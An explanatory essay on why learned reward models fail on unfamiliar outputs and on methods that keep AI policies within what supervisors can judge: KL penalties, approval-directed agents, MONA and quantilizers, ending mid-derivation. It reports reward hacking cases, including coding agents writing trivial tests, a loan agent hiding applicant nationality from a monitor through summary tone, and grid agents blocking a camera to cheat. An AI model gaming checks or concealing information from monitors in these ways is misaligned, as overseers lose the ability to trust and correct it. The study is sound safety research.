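# Restricting an AI model's outputs to what its supervisor can judge, and the tail risk that remains

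## Why a supervisor's judgement fails on unfamiliar outputs

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers first train it on a large amount of existing text, then usually on worked examples of the job they want done, and then often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. For many jobs nobody can write a formula for the score, but people can pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds an approximate score from such choices. This score is most reliable on outputs that resemble the ones people compared. One family of safety proposals therefore tries to keep the model close to outputs that its judges can evaluate.

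### The training loop

A coding assistant, for example, receives a bug report with the code in question and writes a patch, a set of edits meant to fix the bug. In reinforcement learning, the assistant is called a *policy* because in each situation it has some probability of writing each possible patch. Before reinforcement learning starts, the developers save a frozen copy of the assistant, called the *base policy*. It has learned from patches by human programmers and writes patches much like theirs.

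The loop follows a method that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. For the coding assistant, engineers would sample several patches for the same bug and ask reviewers to choose between pairs of them. They then fit a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the reviewers' choices. It takes in a bug report and a patch and returns one number. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise that number. The engineers can collect new comparisons of patches from the improved policy and repeat the process.

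The fitting step usually assumes that a reviewer prefers patch A to patch B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the patches' scores (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). If A scores two points higher, the reviewer picks A about 88% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every patch changes nothing. The score also includes no measure of confidence, so a patch of a kind that no reviewer ever saw gets a score that looks like any other.

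The *supervisor* is whoever or whatever judges the outputs, which may be the reviewers, the reward model that stands in for them, or another AI system. The *proxy reward* is the number that training maximises. The *true reward* is what the designers care about, which here is a patch that fixes the bug, breaks nothing else and leaves code that the next programmer can work on.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model for coding assistants that reads the whole record of an assistant's attempt at a bug and returns a score between 0 and 1. Its labels came from running tests on the finished patches, whereas the example above uses human reviewers. But the scorer is still a learned model, and its training data was limited to attempts by two families of coding model, Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4, on a handful of public collections of bugs.

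### How optimisation finds the scoring errors

Suppose reviewers have compared ten thousand ordinary patches, and the reward model predicts their choices well, even on ordinary patches held back from the fitting. This shows only that the model is accurate on patches like those. The fitting doesn't determine how it will score a patch that suppresses every error message, or one that rewrites the failing test so that it passes. Such a patch is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the training examples, so the reward model can only extrapolate from features that went with good patches before, which may be superficial. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that scorers which never run the code can respond to stylistic patterns instead of whether the patch works. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to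 favour apologies, and the policy under training kept apologising until the training run collapsed.

Optimisation makes scoring errors more common in the policy's output than they were in the original sample, because it selects for outputs that are scored too high. Suppose a reward model scores 999 of a thousand candidate patches correctly, all below the maximum, and gives the maximum to one that is worthless. Its average error is at most a thousandth of the scale, but a procedure that returns the highest-scoring patch will return the worthless one every time. Reinforcement learning reaches the same result gradually, since each round makes the overrated patch more probable. Underrated patches become less probable, so even if the reward model's errors are balanced between too high and too low, the ones that remain in the policy's output will mostly be too high. Liu and colleagues make the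 statistical point that the error that matters is the one at the output optimisation ends up choosing, and that average error over the comparison data is a poor guide to it.

Training also changes which patches the policy produces, so patches that were rare or absent among those the reviewers judged may become common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward model's resulting loss of accuracy the "reward-model generalization gap". When training continues long enough, the proxy reward can keep rising after the true reward has begun to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) and several earlier studies have measured this pattern, called *over-optimisation*.

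In the SWE-RM work, Shum and colleagues had reward models pick the best of several attempts to fix the same bug. With fewer than about 5,000 training examples, a reward model could pick *worse* attempts when it had more to choose from. They attributed this to unfamiliar attempts, which a larger pool is more likely to contain. That is plausible, but a larger pool also gives the model more chances to misjudge a familiar attempt, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. They also found two reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, but training with one led to steady improvement and training with the other ended in collapse. Testing a reward model on a fixed set of attempts evidently misses something that matters when a policy is trained against it.

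Collecting new human labels during training narrows the gap between the outputs people have judged and those the policy now produces, but it helps only as far as people can judge the new outputs. In some of the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues sent new outputs to human labellers throughout training and refitted the reward model nineteen times after the initial fit. Their summarisation models still mostly copied whole sentences from the articles, and the labellers liked the results. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had correctly learned what the labellers preferred, and the flaw was in the labels. Similarly, a reviewer who can't follow a code patch will still label it, and more labels of that sort make the reward model better at predicting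 the reviewer's label but not at recognising a good patch.

### Limiting what the policy may output

The alternative is to restrict the policy so that the supervisor scores only outputs it can evaluate. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains why. In many applications of reinforcement learning, an unfamiliar situation is worth exploring because trying it reveals its true reward. But when the only source of reward is a learned model that is accurate on typical responses, trying an atypical response does not reveal its true reward, so it makes sense to avoid it.

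*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines "typical" relative to a base policy. It defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. For example, average speed in a traffic system is a reasonable proxy for short journeys under ordinary human driving, because faster traffic then does mean shorter journeys. In situations and actions that the base policy rarely or never produces, the two rewards may differ by any amount. This definition gives a designer a reason to stay near the base policy. It also makes the base policy a natural benchmark, because if training leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's, it would have been better not to train.

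One way to impose the restriction is for the supervisor to reject whatever it doesn't understand. A reviewer who can't see why a patch rewrites the login code gives it a low score, however well it seems to run, and the assistant learns to write patches that the reviewer can follow. This method doesn't require a base policy, but the supervisor has to notice when it doesn't understand an output. The supervisor will also reject good patches whose merits are hard to see.

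A *penalty* on distance from the base policy requires less of the supervisor. The reward model scores every patch as before, and the training algorithm subtracts an amount that grows as the policy makes the patch more probable than the base policy did. A high enough score can still outweigh the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives an older name for this practice, "conservative fine-tuning", and Ziegler and colleagues wrote that one of its purposes is to keep the policy near "the range where r is valid", where r is the learned reward. The penalty became a standard part of RLHF, but reinforcement learning for language models no longer always includes it. In *Lecture 10* of a course on the later stages of model training, Lambert lists several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents that leave it out.

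The remaining option is an explicit *boundary*. The designers mark out a set of outputs on which they trust the reward model, let the policy optimise freely inside it, and give anything outside the lowest possible value. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary around the reward model's training data, because outputs familiar to the reward model are not always close to the base policy. If reviewers compared patches from five different assistants, for example, the reward model may be reliable on many patches that one particular base policy would hardly ever write, and a distance penalty would needlessly discourage those. Conversely, the base policy may write kinds of patches that the reviewers never saw.

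### Support, density ratio and KL divergence

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. Dai and colleagues apply this definition to individual actions, which in their setting are the next word fragments. Taken literally, it excludes almost nothing, because a language model normally gives every possible continuation at least a tiny probability. In practice, somebody has to choose a threshold below which a probability counts as zero.

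The *density ratio* of an output is its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the base policy. If the base policy rewrites a test in 1% of its patches and the trained policy does so in 10%, the ratio is 10. Ratios compound over long outputs because the probability of a patch is the product of the probabilities of its successive fragments. If each of 500 fragments becomes 1% more probable, the whole patch becomes about 145 times more probable.

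*KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) turns the ratios into a single figure for the whole distribution. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the policy's own outputs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the base policy and y is an output. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. In the example, the policy rewrites a test 10% of the time and the base policy does so 1% of the time, which contributes 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01), or about 0.230. The policy does something else 90% of the time, compared with 99% for the base policy. If the mix of those other actions stays the same, they contribute 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99), or about −0.086. The sum is about 0.14 nats.

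The KL divergence averages over the trained policy's outputs, so it becomes infinite if that policy gives any probability to something the base policy never does. It barely rises, however, if the trained policy drops something the base policy does occasionally. If the base assistant asks for confirmation before deleting a file in 1% of its patches and the trained one never asks, the divergence from that change alone is 0.01 nats. The divergence can also be low when some ratios are very large, provided those outputs remain rare. Raising an action's frequency from one patch in a million to one in a thousand gives a ratio of 1,000 but a KL divergence of about 0.006 nats, far less than in the example with the tests.

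### Two separate worries

Even if the restriction works as intended and the trained assistant stays close to its base policy, harm can still come from bad outputs that are *permitted but rare*. The base policy learned from human code, some of it careless and a little of it malicious, so it may have a tiny probability of writing, say, a patch that copies passwords into a public log. Staying close to the base policy doesn't remove that possibility. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) sketches why for the distance penalty: if the base policy has any probability of a bad output, so does the policy that best trades reward against the penalty, and lowering that probability further would reduce the total that training maximises. The patch can also become a good deal more common while the assistant stays close to the base policy,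 as the last calculation shows. If one patch in a thousand were bad in this way, a test of a few hundred would probably miss it.

The other worry is how the model behaves in situations that never came up in training. A KL penalty compares the trained policy with the base policy only in situations the trained policy reaches during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines the divergence as an average over the states that the policy reaches. Suppose every bug report in training concerned a web application, and a hospital then uses the assistant on the software of an infusion pump. No reviewer has scored its patches for such a device, and no penalty has kept them close to the base policy's. Yet training on web applications has changed the network that now writes code for the pump. That change may be harmless there, but the low divergence recorded in training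 is no evidence either way, because it was measured in other situations.

These two problems need different checks, even though both involve something unfamiliar and a good average score can hide both. The assistant can produce the patch that leaks passwords on ordinary bug reports, so enough samples on those reports would eventually reveal it. Samples on web applications, however many, don't show what the assistant does with an infusion pump. If a base policy never wrote a bad patch for any web application, that would settle the first problem for web applications, but the hospital still wouldn't know how the assistant would handle its pump.

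## Approving only actions the supervisor understands

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why it wouldn't be enough for the supervisor to reject whatever it doesn't understand. He was commenting on an essay about reward engineering, the problem of choosing what to reward an AI system for, by Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop RLHF. They were discussing *agents*, policies that take a series of actions to complete a task. Christiano thought the rule would limit the AI's abilities too much, and that the obvious ways of relaxing it would make it unsafe again.

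### Approval-directed agents and informed oversight

Christiano had proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. Such an agent, which he calls Arthur, takes whichever action its supervisor, Hugh, would rate most highly. Hugh rates an action by what he expects it to lead to, without waiting for the result. If Arthur could achieve an excellent result through an action whose purpose Hugh doesn't understand, Hugh has no reason to rate the action highly, so Arthur doesn't take it. Christiano found it comforting that no other procedure would produce actions Hugh rates higher, but he acknowledged that an optimal agent might achieve results Hugh would like by means Hugh couldn't foresee.

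*Informed oversight* means that the supervisor can work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Christiano's first example was an agent that is supposed to produce original art. The agent may know that it has copied a picture when the supervisor can't tell. Dai didn't see why that mattered much. In a later example with higher stakes, a company wants an agent to protect its network and rewards it whenever the network seems to have escaped attack. The agent can earn that reward by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. The company may miss this even if it records every bit that crosses the network, because it doesn't understand what the bits do.

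In Christiano's larger plan, the supervisor is supposed to be more capable than the agent. Under *iterated amplification*, a person assisted by the current AI system supervises the training of the next one. Dai therefore wondered how the agent could know anything its supervisor didn't. Christiano answered that training adjusts the agent over many examples, from which it may absorb patterns that nobody has put into words. The supervisor could look through the same examples but might not find the same patterns.

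### Dai's question and Christiano's replies

Dai suggested that the supervisor give a low rating to any action whose rationale it can't see. The agent would then do no better than the supervisor, which he thought acceptable because amplification would raise the supervisor's ability later. If the rule turned out too strict, the agent could submit an explanation with each action.

Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons nobody understands. Suppose a compiler setting stops a program from crashing, and no engineer can work out why. A supervisor that insists on a reason would never allow the setting. Christiano thought it plausible that people depend on regularities like this for much of their intelligent behaviour, so an agent that couldn't use them would be less competitive than one trained without the rule. Amplification might not close the gap, because by the time the supervisor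 can explain the compiler setting, the agent is more capable too, and there are new actions that are harder to explain.

The agent's explanations are of limited help to the supervisor in judging its actions. The agent explains why its action is good, but sometimes the supervisor needs to hear why it is bad. A second AI system could argue the other side, an approach called *debate*, but Christiano considered it an open question whether debate works. And if the agent's knowledge consists of a subtle pattern across its training data, an explanation may not convey it.

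Dai then asked why the supervisor couldn't accept the compiler setting because it had worked, since anyone can check that the program has stopped crashing. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem. A supervisor that accepts "it worked" relies on its own view of the results, and the agent may know something about them that the supervisor doesn't, for example that the setting only switched off the crash reports.

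He also doubted that anyone could apply the rule as stated. Any action has many consequences that the supervisor understands and many that it doesn't, so actions can't be cleanly divided into understood and not understood. If an action is unacceptable for a reason the supervisor hasn't noticed, the supervisor won't know to penalise it.

Dai offered a softer test, in which the supervisor asks how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. This would sometimes let through an action with unforeseen bad effects, but a supervisor making its own decisions would make the same mistakes. Christiano rejected the comparison because people who reach a sophisticated decision normally understand why it should work. He allowed an exception for people who find their decisions by running a very powerful search, which he considered dangerous for the same reason the agent is dangerous.

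Christiano later conceded that supervisors sometimes expect an action to turn out well simply because similar actions have done so before, and he didn't think they could give up this reasoning without becoming less competitive. If they keep it, even approval-directed agents that get no credit for results face the risk, which blurs the contrast above. Dai pointed out that people face it too. Someone who tries many defences against hackers, and checks each with a faulty detector, may find one that merely fools the detector and then use it everywhere. That seems right, but the danger grows with the number of things tried, and reinforcement learning tries far more than a person does.

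Another participant described an agent that explanations would not catch. It searches all possible plans for one that serves a malicious goal and also looks good to the supervisor under some normal explanation, then presents both the plan and the explanation. Dai objected that a similar agent that cared slightly more about approval and slightly less about the malicious goal would earn higher ratings, so continued training should remove the malice. The participant agreed in theory but replied that reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best agent. Dai's argument also depends on the malicious goal lowering the agent's approval. If the harmful plan looks as good as the best honest one, both get the same score and training won't favour the honest one. Dai was more worried about over-optimisation of the supervisor's approval, which can happen without a malicious goal.

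### Approval without reward for outcomes

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned approval-directed training into a method they could test on language models. They target *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high proxy reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. They call a hack *multi-step* when at least two of its steps are necessary and none is sufficient alone. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests can write very easy ones and then poor code that passes them.

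Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. In situation s_i it favours the action a that maximises

$$r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

where r is the reward at each step, the expectation covers what may happen afterwards, and γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Writing an easy test raises the later reward for passing it, so training makes easy tests more common. MONA drops the sum over later rewards and puts the supervisor's forecast in its place:

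$$r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the *approval*, the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted (myopic), so the foresight has to come from the supervisor. In practice the developers split each recorded attempt into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and run their usual training algorithm on the steps.

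This works even if the supervisor doesn't know that easy tests are a problem, because the agent gains nothing at the test-writing step from the easy pass that comes later. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the situation it brings about directly, its immediate reward and its approval. Because approval is included, the agent can still gain by misleading its supervisor about the present step.

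### The three test environments

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a small Python problem and then wrote code to pass them. A frozen model graded the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The code was rewarded for the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used the same scores for ordinary reinforcement learning and for MONA. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent's code called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents finished with higher measured reward but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The prompt told the model to be a "bad programmer" because Gemini was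 otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. The researchers believed this instruction affected what the model explored.

The second environment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from its summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA agents averaged about 0.4 and ordinary agents averaged more, although the monitor, which penalised any mention of nationality, detected almost none in either group's summaries.

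The ordinary agents conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the teacher was Welsh, which meant the loan should be accepted, the agent wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the agent wrote of "very little disposable income". Swapping nationalities in this way greatly reduced the ordinary agents' reward but left the MONA agents' reward about the same, so the ordinary agents' decisions depended on nationality.

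Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a four-by-four grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, but the designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes its final rates for neural-network agents from the DeepMind team's released results, so these rates are not an independent replication. After ordinary training, agents cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After training with MONA, they cheated in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

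That comparison also favored MONA because the researchers calculated its approval from a policy that already did the task in the intended way, which no real supervisor would have. They also tested a simpler version of the agent with random noise added to the approval. When fully short-sighted, it did the task less reliably, but when it looked a few steps ahead, it could still perform well without cheating. When it looked further ahead, cheating returned. How far the agent can safely look ahead depends on how many steps the hack takes, which a designer usually won't know.

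Farquhar and colleagues tested whether short-sighted training had worked only because the agents never came across the hack. They started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the cheating and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This is good evidence that the training had changed the incentive itself, at least in a small grid with accurate approval.

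### When approval depends on results

One of the loan experiments illustrates Christiano's warning about "it worked". The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker, let it accept or reject the loan, and used the resulting reward as the approval instead of asking a model to judge the summary. The agent being trained could no longer coordinate with its own later step, but it learned to use the tone of the summary to steer the frozen copy towards the decision that matched the applicant's nationality. Multi-step hacking therefore returned even though the optimisation was still short-sighted.

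Farquhar and colleagues therefore ranked ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest and most restrictive, the supervisor asks whether an action would help if the supervisor had to finish the task itself. In a looser version, which they expect to be the right choice in many cases, the supervisor predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, but doesn't watch what the agent does next. The supervisor can also delegate the prediction to a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Traders in such a market might notice the coded nationality in a loan summary, correctly predict a high reward, and never mention why. In the version that depends most on results, the supervisor lets the whole task play out and uses the reward it observes, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

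MONA meets Christiano's objection only if the supervisor's forecasts are free of the same contamination. Excluding an action's results from its approval doesn't ensure this, because the supervisor's forecasts draw on experience. If a supervisor has learned from past loans that summaries with a certain tone lead to profitable decisions, it may approve that tone in advance. Christiano had this risk in mind when he said that approval-directed agents could go wrong even without hindsight.

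Heath tried approval from learned models, which is closer to what a practical system would use. He trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. His best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He attributed this low rate to too little optimisation, which is plausible, since his runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps and the original experiments used about a million. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that his method prevents it, because an agent that can barely push one box into the hole has had little chance to discover a trick that needs two. His method also needs examples of cheating to train on. A supervisor that can supply those already knows about the hack, whereas MONA is meant to deal with hacks that the supervisor can't detect.

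### The price of staying intelligible

Farquhar and colleagues largely accept Christiano's point about competitiveness. Their example is the 37th move of the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took the move for a blunder and recognised its brilliance only after the game. A supervisor who had to approve moves in advance would have rated it poorly, so MONA would have had great difficulty producing it. In Go this would be purely a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward may be wrong, a high-scoring strategy the supervisor doesn't understand could be brilliant or could be exploiting an error, and the supervisor often can't tell which.

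The loss is smaller than if the agent copied its supervisor. Judging a plan is often easier than thinking of one, so a supervisor can approve good actions it would never have thought of. The researchers also proved that if the approval equals the return an expert would go on to achieve after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert from every situation, because each choice is at least as good as the expert's would have been at that step. The result concerns the measured reward, and it assumes that somebody can accurately estimate the expert's future return, which is much of the difficulty in a long task.

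In the coding environment, the restriction did not reduce true reward. MONA agents scored lower on the proxy but wrote better programs. But none of the three environments contained a good strategy that the supervisor would not have appreciated, so the experiments don't measure the loss that Christiano described. The researchers thought that loss too great for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could still mostly detect and correct, and advised developers to try closer monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable.

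### Deception within a single step

Approval in MONA is a score, so a supervisor that partly understands an action can give it a middling one, and nobody has to sort actions into those they understand and those they don't. But the lack of a clear line between the two, which Christiano pointed out, becomes a problem again when the designers decide what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making a step no larger than the supervisor can evaluate accurately, and smaller than anything that could do unacceptable damage by itself. A reviewer may be able to evaluate a coding agent's work one function at a time. But if the agent submits a rewritten payment system as one step, all the planning that MONA was meant to expose happens inside that step, where the method has no effect. Even in the small coding environment, an agent could, without planning across steps, write a program that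 recognises each test input and prints the expected answer.

The malicious plan with a normal explanation can also fit within a single step. An agent gains from any proposal that looks better than it is, and the researchers warn that letting it argue for its actions may make such hacks more likely. MONA is still a reasonable approach here, because it is probably harder to mislead a person about one step than about the result of several weeks' work. And where no single step can do lasting harm (the *low-stakes* case), the supervisor can correct its mistakes as it discovers them. MONA reduces the harm from the supervisor's ignorance when a hack is spread over several steps, but it does not provide informed oversight, because the supervisor understands no more than before.

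Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour either. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step looks good by itself, and then be able to complete the hack. It may also have goals from earlier training that MONA never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues consider an accidental hack much less dangerous than one found through optimisation. That seems right for long, intricate schemes, but less so for short ones.

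They also considered the main alternative, a KL penalty, but objected that distance from the starting model isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Their loan experiment shows that the starting model still matters. In one run they accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so training rewarded the ordinary agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still avoided the subject and hid the information in its tone. The researchers attributed this to a reluctance the model already had before reinforcement learning.

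## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

A *quantilizer* picks at random among the better actions that a base policy might ordinarily take, rather than always choosing the best one. It relies on a base policy whose ordinary actions rarely do much harm, whereas MONA relies on a supervisor who can forecast which actions will help. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the method in *Quantilizers* (2016). The paper deals with powerful AI systems whose stated goal leaves out some of what their operators care about, such as a trading system that makes money without regard for whether it crashes the market.

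### The definition and the 1/q bound

The coding assistant's base policy could write many different patches for one bug. A quantilizer ranks them by proxy reward. Starting from the top, it collects patches until their probabilities under the base policy add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of the collected patches at random, in proportion to those probabilities. With q = 0.1, it returns a random patch from the highest-scoring tenth of what the base policy would write. With q = 1, it matches the base policy, and as q approaches zero, it approaches always picking the highest-scoring patch the base policy could write. Because q is a share of probability rather than of the number of patches, a thousand trivial variants of one strange patch count only for their combined probability under the base policy.

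If π₀ is the base policy and π_q the quantilizer, each patch in the top fraction has probability

$$\pi_q(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}$$

and every patch below it has probability zero. (A patch that straddles the boundary gets whatever probability is left over.) The density ratio therefore never exceeds 1/q. Now let c(a) be the harm that patch a does and the proxy reward misses, and suppose that c is never negative. Then

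$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives this limit as 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. If the base assistant's patches cause an average of $2 of unnoticed damage each, a 0.01-quantilizer's patches cause at most $200 each on average, even if nobody knows what the damage consists of.

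How close the harm comes to that ceiling depends on where the harmful patches rank. If they are equally common at every score, quantilizing adds no expected harm. The hundredfold increase happens only if all the harm lies in the top 1%, which reward hacking makes a realistic worry.

A fixed pass mark would not give the same protection. If an agent may take any action that scores above 0.95, and the base policy reaches 0.95 once in a billion attempts, the density ratio can be a billion. The agent might also pass by building a second agent that maximises the score. MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid this, provided the base policy would very rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser.

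### What the optimality theorem assumes

Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy reward. Suppose a policy chose some patch more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does. If only that patch were harmful, the policy's expected harm would be more than 1/q times the base policy's. So a policy that keeps the guarantee no matter which patches are harmful can't choose any patch more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does. A quantilizer gets the most expected proxy reward under that cap by giving the top-scoring patch as much probability as the cap allows, then the next patch, and so on until the probability runs out.

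The theorem assumes the designers know only that the unknown cost is never negative and that its average under the base policy is tolerable, so the guarantee must hold even for the worst cost function that fits those two facts. Designers who know more can do better. For example, if they are sure that changing a code comment can't do harm, they may as well let the assistant write the highest-scoring comment it can find.

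The unknown cost can be the amount by which the proxy reward overstates the true reward. If that overstatement averages k under the base policy, and the proxy never understates the true reward, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. Because k/q grows as q shrinks, a small average error supports only a moderate amount of selection. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the base policy's patches average 0.50, and k is 0.02. Copying the base policy then guarantees an expected true reward of at least 0.48. If the best tenth of its patches average 0.90, a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees at least 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. If the best hundredth average 0.97, a 0.01-quantilizer guarantees only 0.97 − 2.00 = −1.03, which is useless because no score can fall below 0.

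### When the proxy misses benefits as well as harms

Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) drops the strong assumption that the hidden part of the reward can only hurt. Carey writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus this hidden part. The base policy consists of demonstrations by a teacher who may forget to mention some possible failures but doesn't often commit them, so the hidden part averages no worse than −k over the demonstrations. The best strategy then depends on how good or bad the hidden part of a single action can be.

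If the hidden part can be arbitrarily bad but never better than zero, Taylor's theorem applies and a quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If it can instead be arbitrarily good but never worse than some fixed loss, an agent that maximises the proxy reward can lose no more than that amount, and an agent that copies the demonstrations loses at most k on average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that no strategy in between can guarantee more than the better of these two. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only exact copying has any guarantee.

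Copying does better in that last case because a quantilizer also makes some actions rarer. The base assistant may occasionally add a check that prevents a serious failure, and the reward model may not reward it. The base policy's average then looks acceptable partly because these checks offset some harmful patches. A quantilizer may drop the checks and keep the harmful patches. Carey calculated that if the hidden part of an action can be as good as +c, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 99c for q = 0.01.

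Carey thought the case without limits was the realistic one for an AI system that acts freely in the world, since ordinary actions can have very large effects, good or bad. For narrower tasks, *When to use quantilization* lists four conditions that would have to hold: doing somewhat better than a human is enough, the reward and the demonstrations together contain everything important, the system doesn't make large unseen benefits rarer, and the proxy reward rises steeply enough to make departing from the demonstrations worthwhile. Patching an isolated program might meet these conditions, but running a company for a year would not.

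Carey also compared quantilizing with the common practice of maximising a weighted sum of the proxy reward and a score for resembling the demonstrations. Such an agent usually settles on one action. If actions are continuous, such as the force applied to a robot's joint, any exact action has zero probability under the demonstrations, so the hidden loss has no bound.

### Carey's experiments

Carey then tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a deliberately flawed proxy reward. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills must reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely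 and earns points.

People supplied 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. Carey ranked the attempts by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q, for values of q between 0.5 and 0.01. For comparison, one network imitated all the attempts, and a reinforcement-learning agent maximised the proxy.

The reinforcement-learning agents exploited the flaw every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. All three earned a high proxy reward but a low true one, and the quantilizers beat them in every environment. The 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation in Hopper, where larger values of q made little difference, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Carey's abstract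 overstates the results by saying that quantilization outperformed the baselines.

The pattern also doesn't match the theory. Of the three environments, only Video Pinball has a hidden reward that can never be positive, so the theorem gives a guarantee only there, yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. Carey pointed out that the theorem describes an ideal quantilizer, whereas these networks learned from a sample of attempts and imitated it imperfectly. The samples were small, with fewer than four games in the top 1% of 380 pinball games. Hopper had the most data, and in its human demonstrations the forward lean went with good performance, so either fact could explain the success there. The experiments are decent evidence that copying good attempts is safer than maximising a bad proxy, but they provide little evidence about whether the 1/q bound holds in practice.

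### Best-of-n sampling

*Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. But engineers commonly use a closely related method, *best-of-n sampling*, in which they draw n outputs from the base policy, score them all and keep the highest-scoring one. Shum and colleagues used it to test their reward models.

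A similar bound applies because the method can return a particular patch only if that patch is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the patch's probability under the base policy. The density ratio is therefore at most n, so the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most n times its expected value under the base policy.

To find the KL divergence, let u be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score below the one returned. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and if no two outputs tie, this is also the density ratio. The average of its logarithm is

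$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n\,u^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

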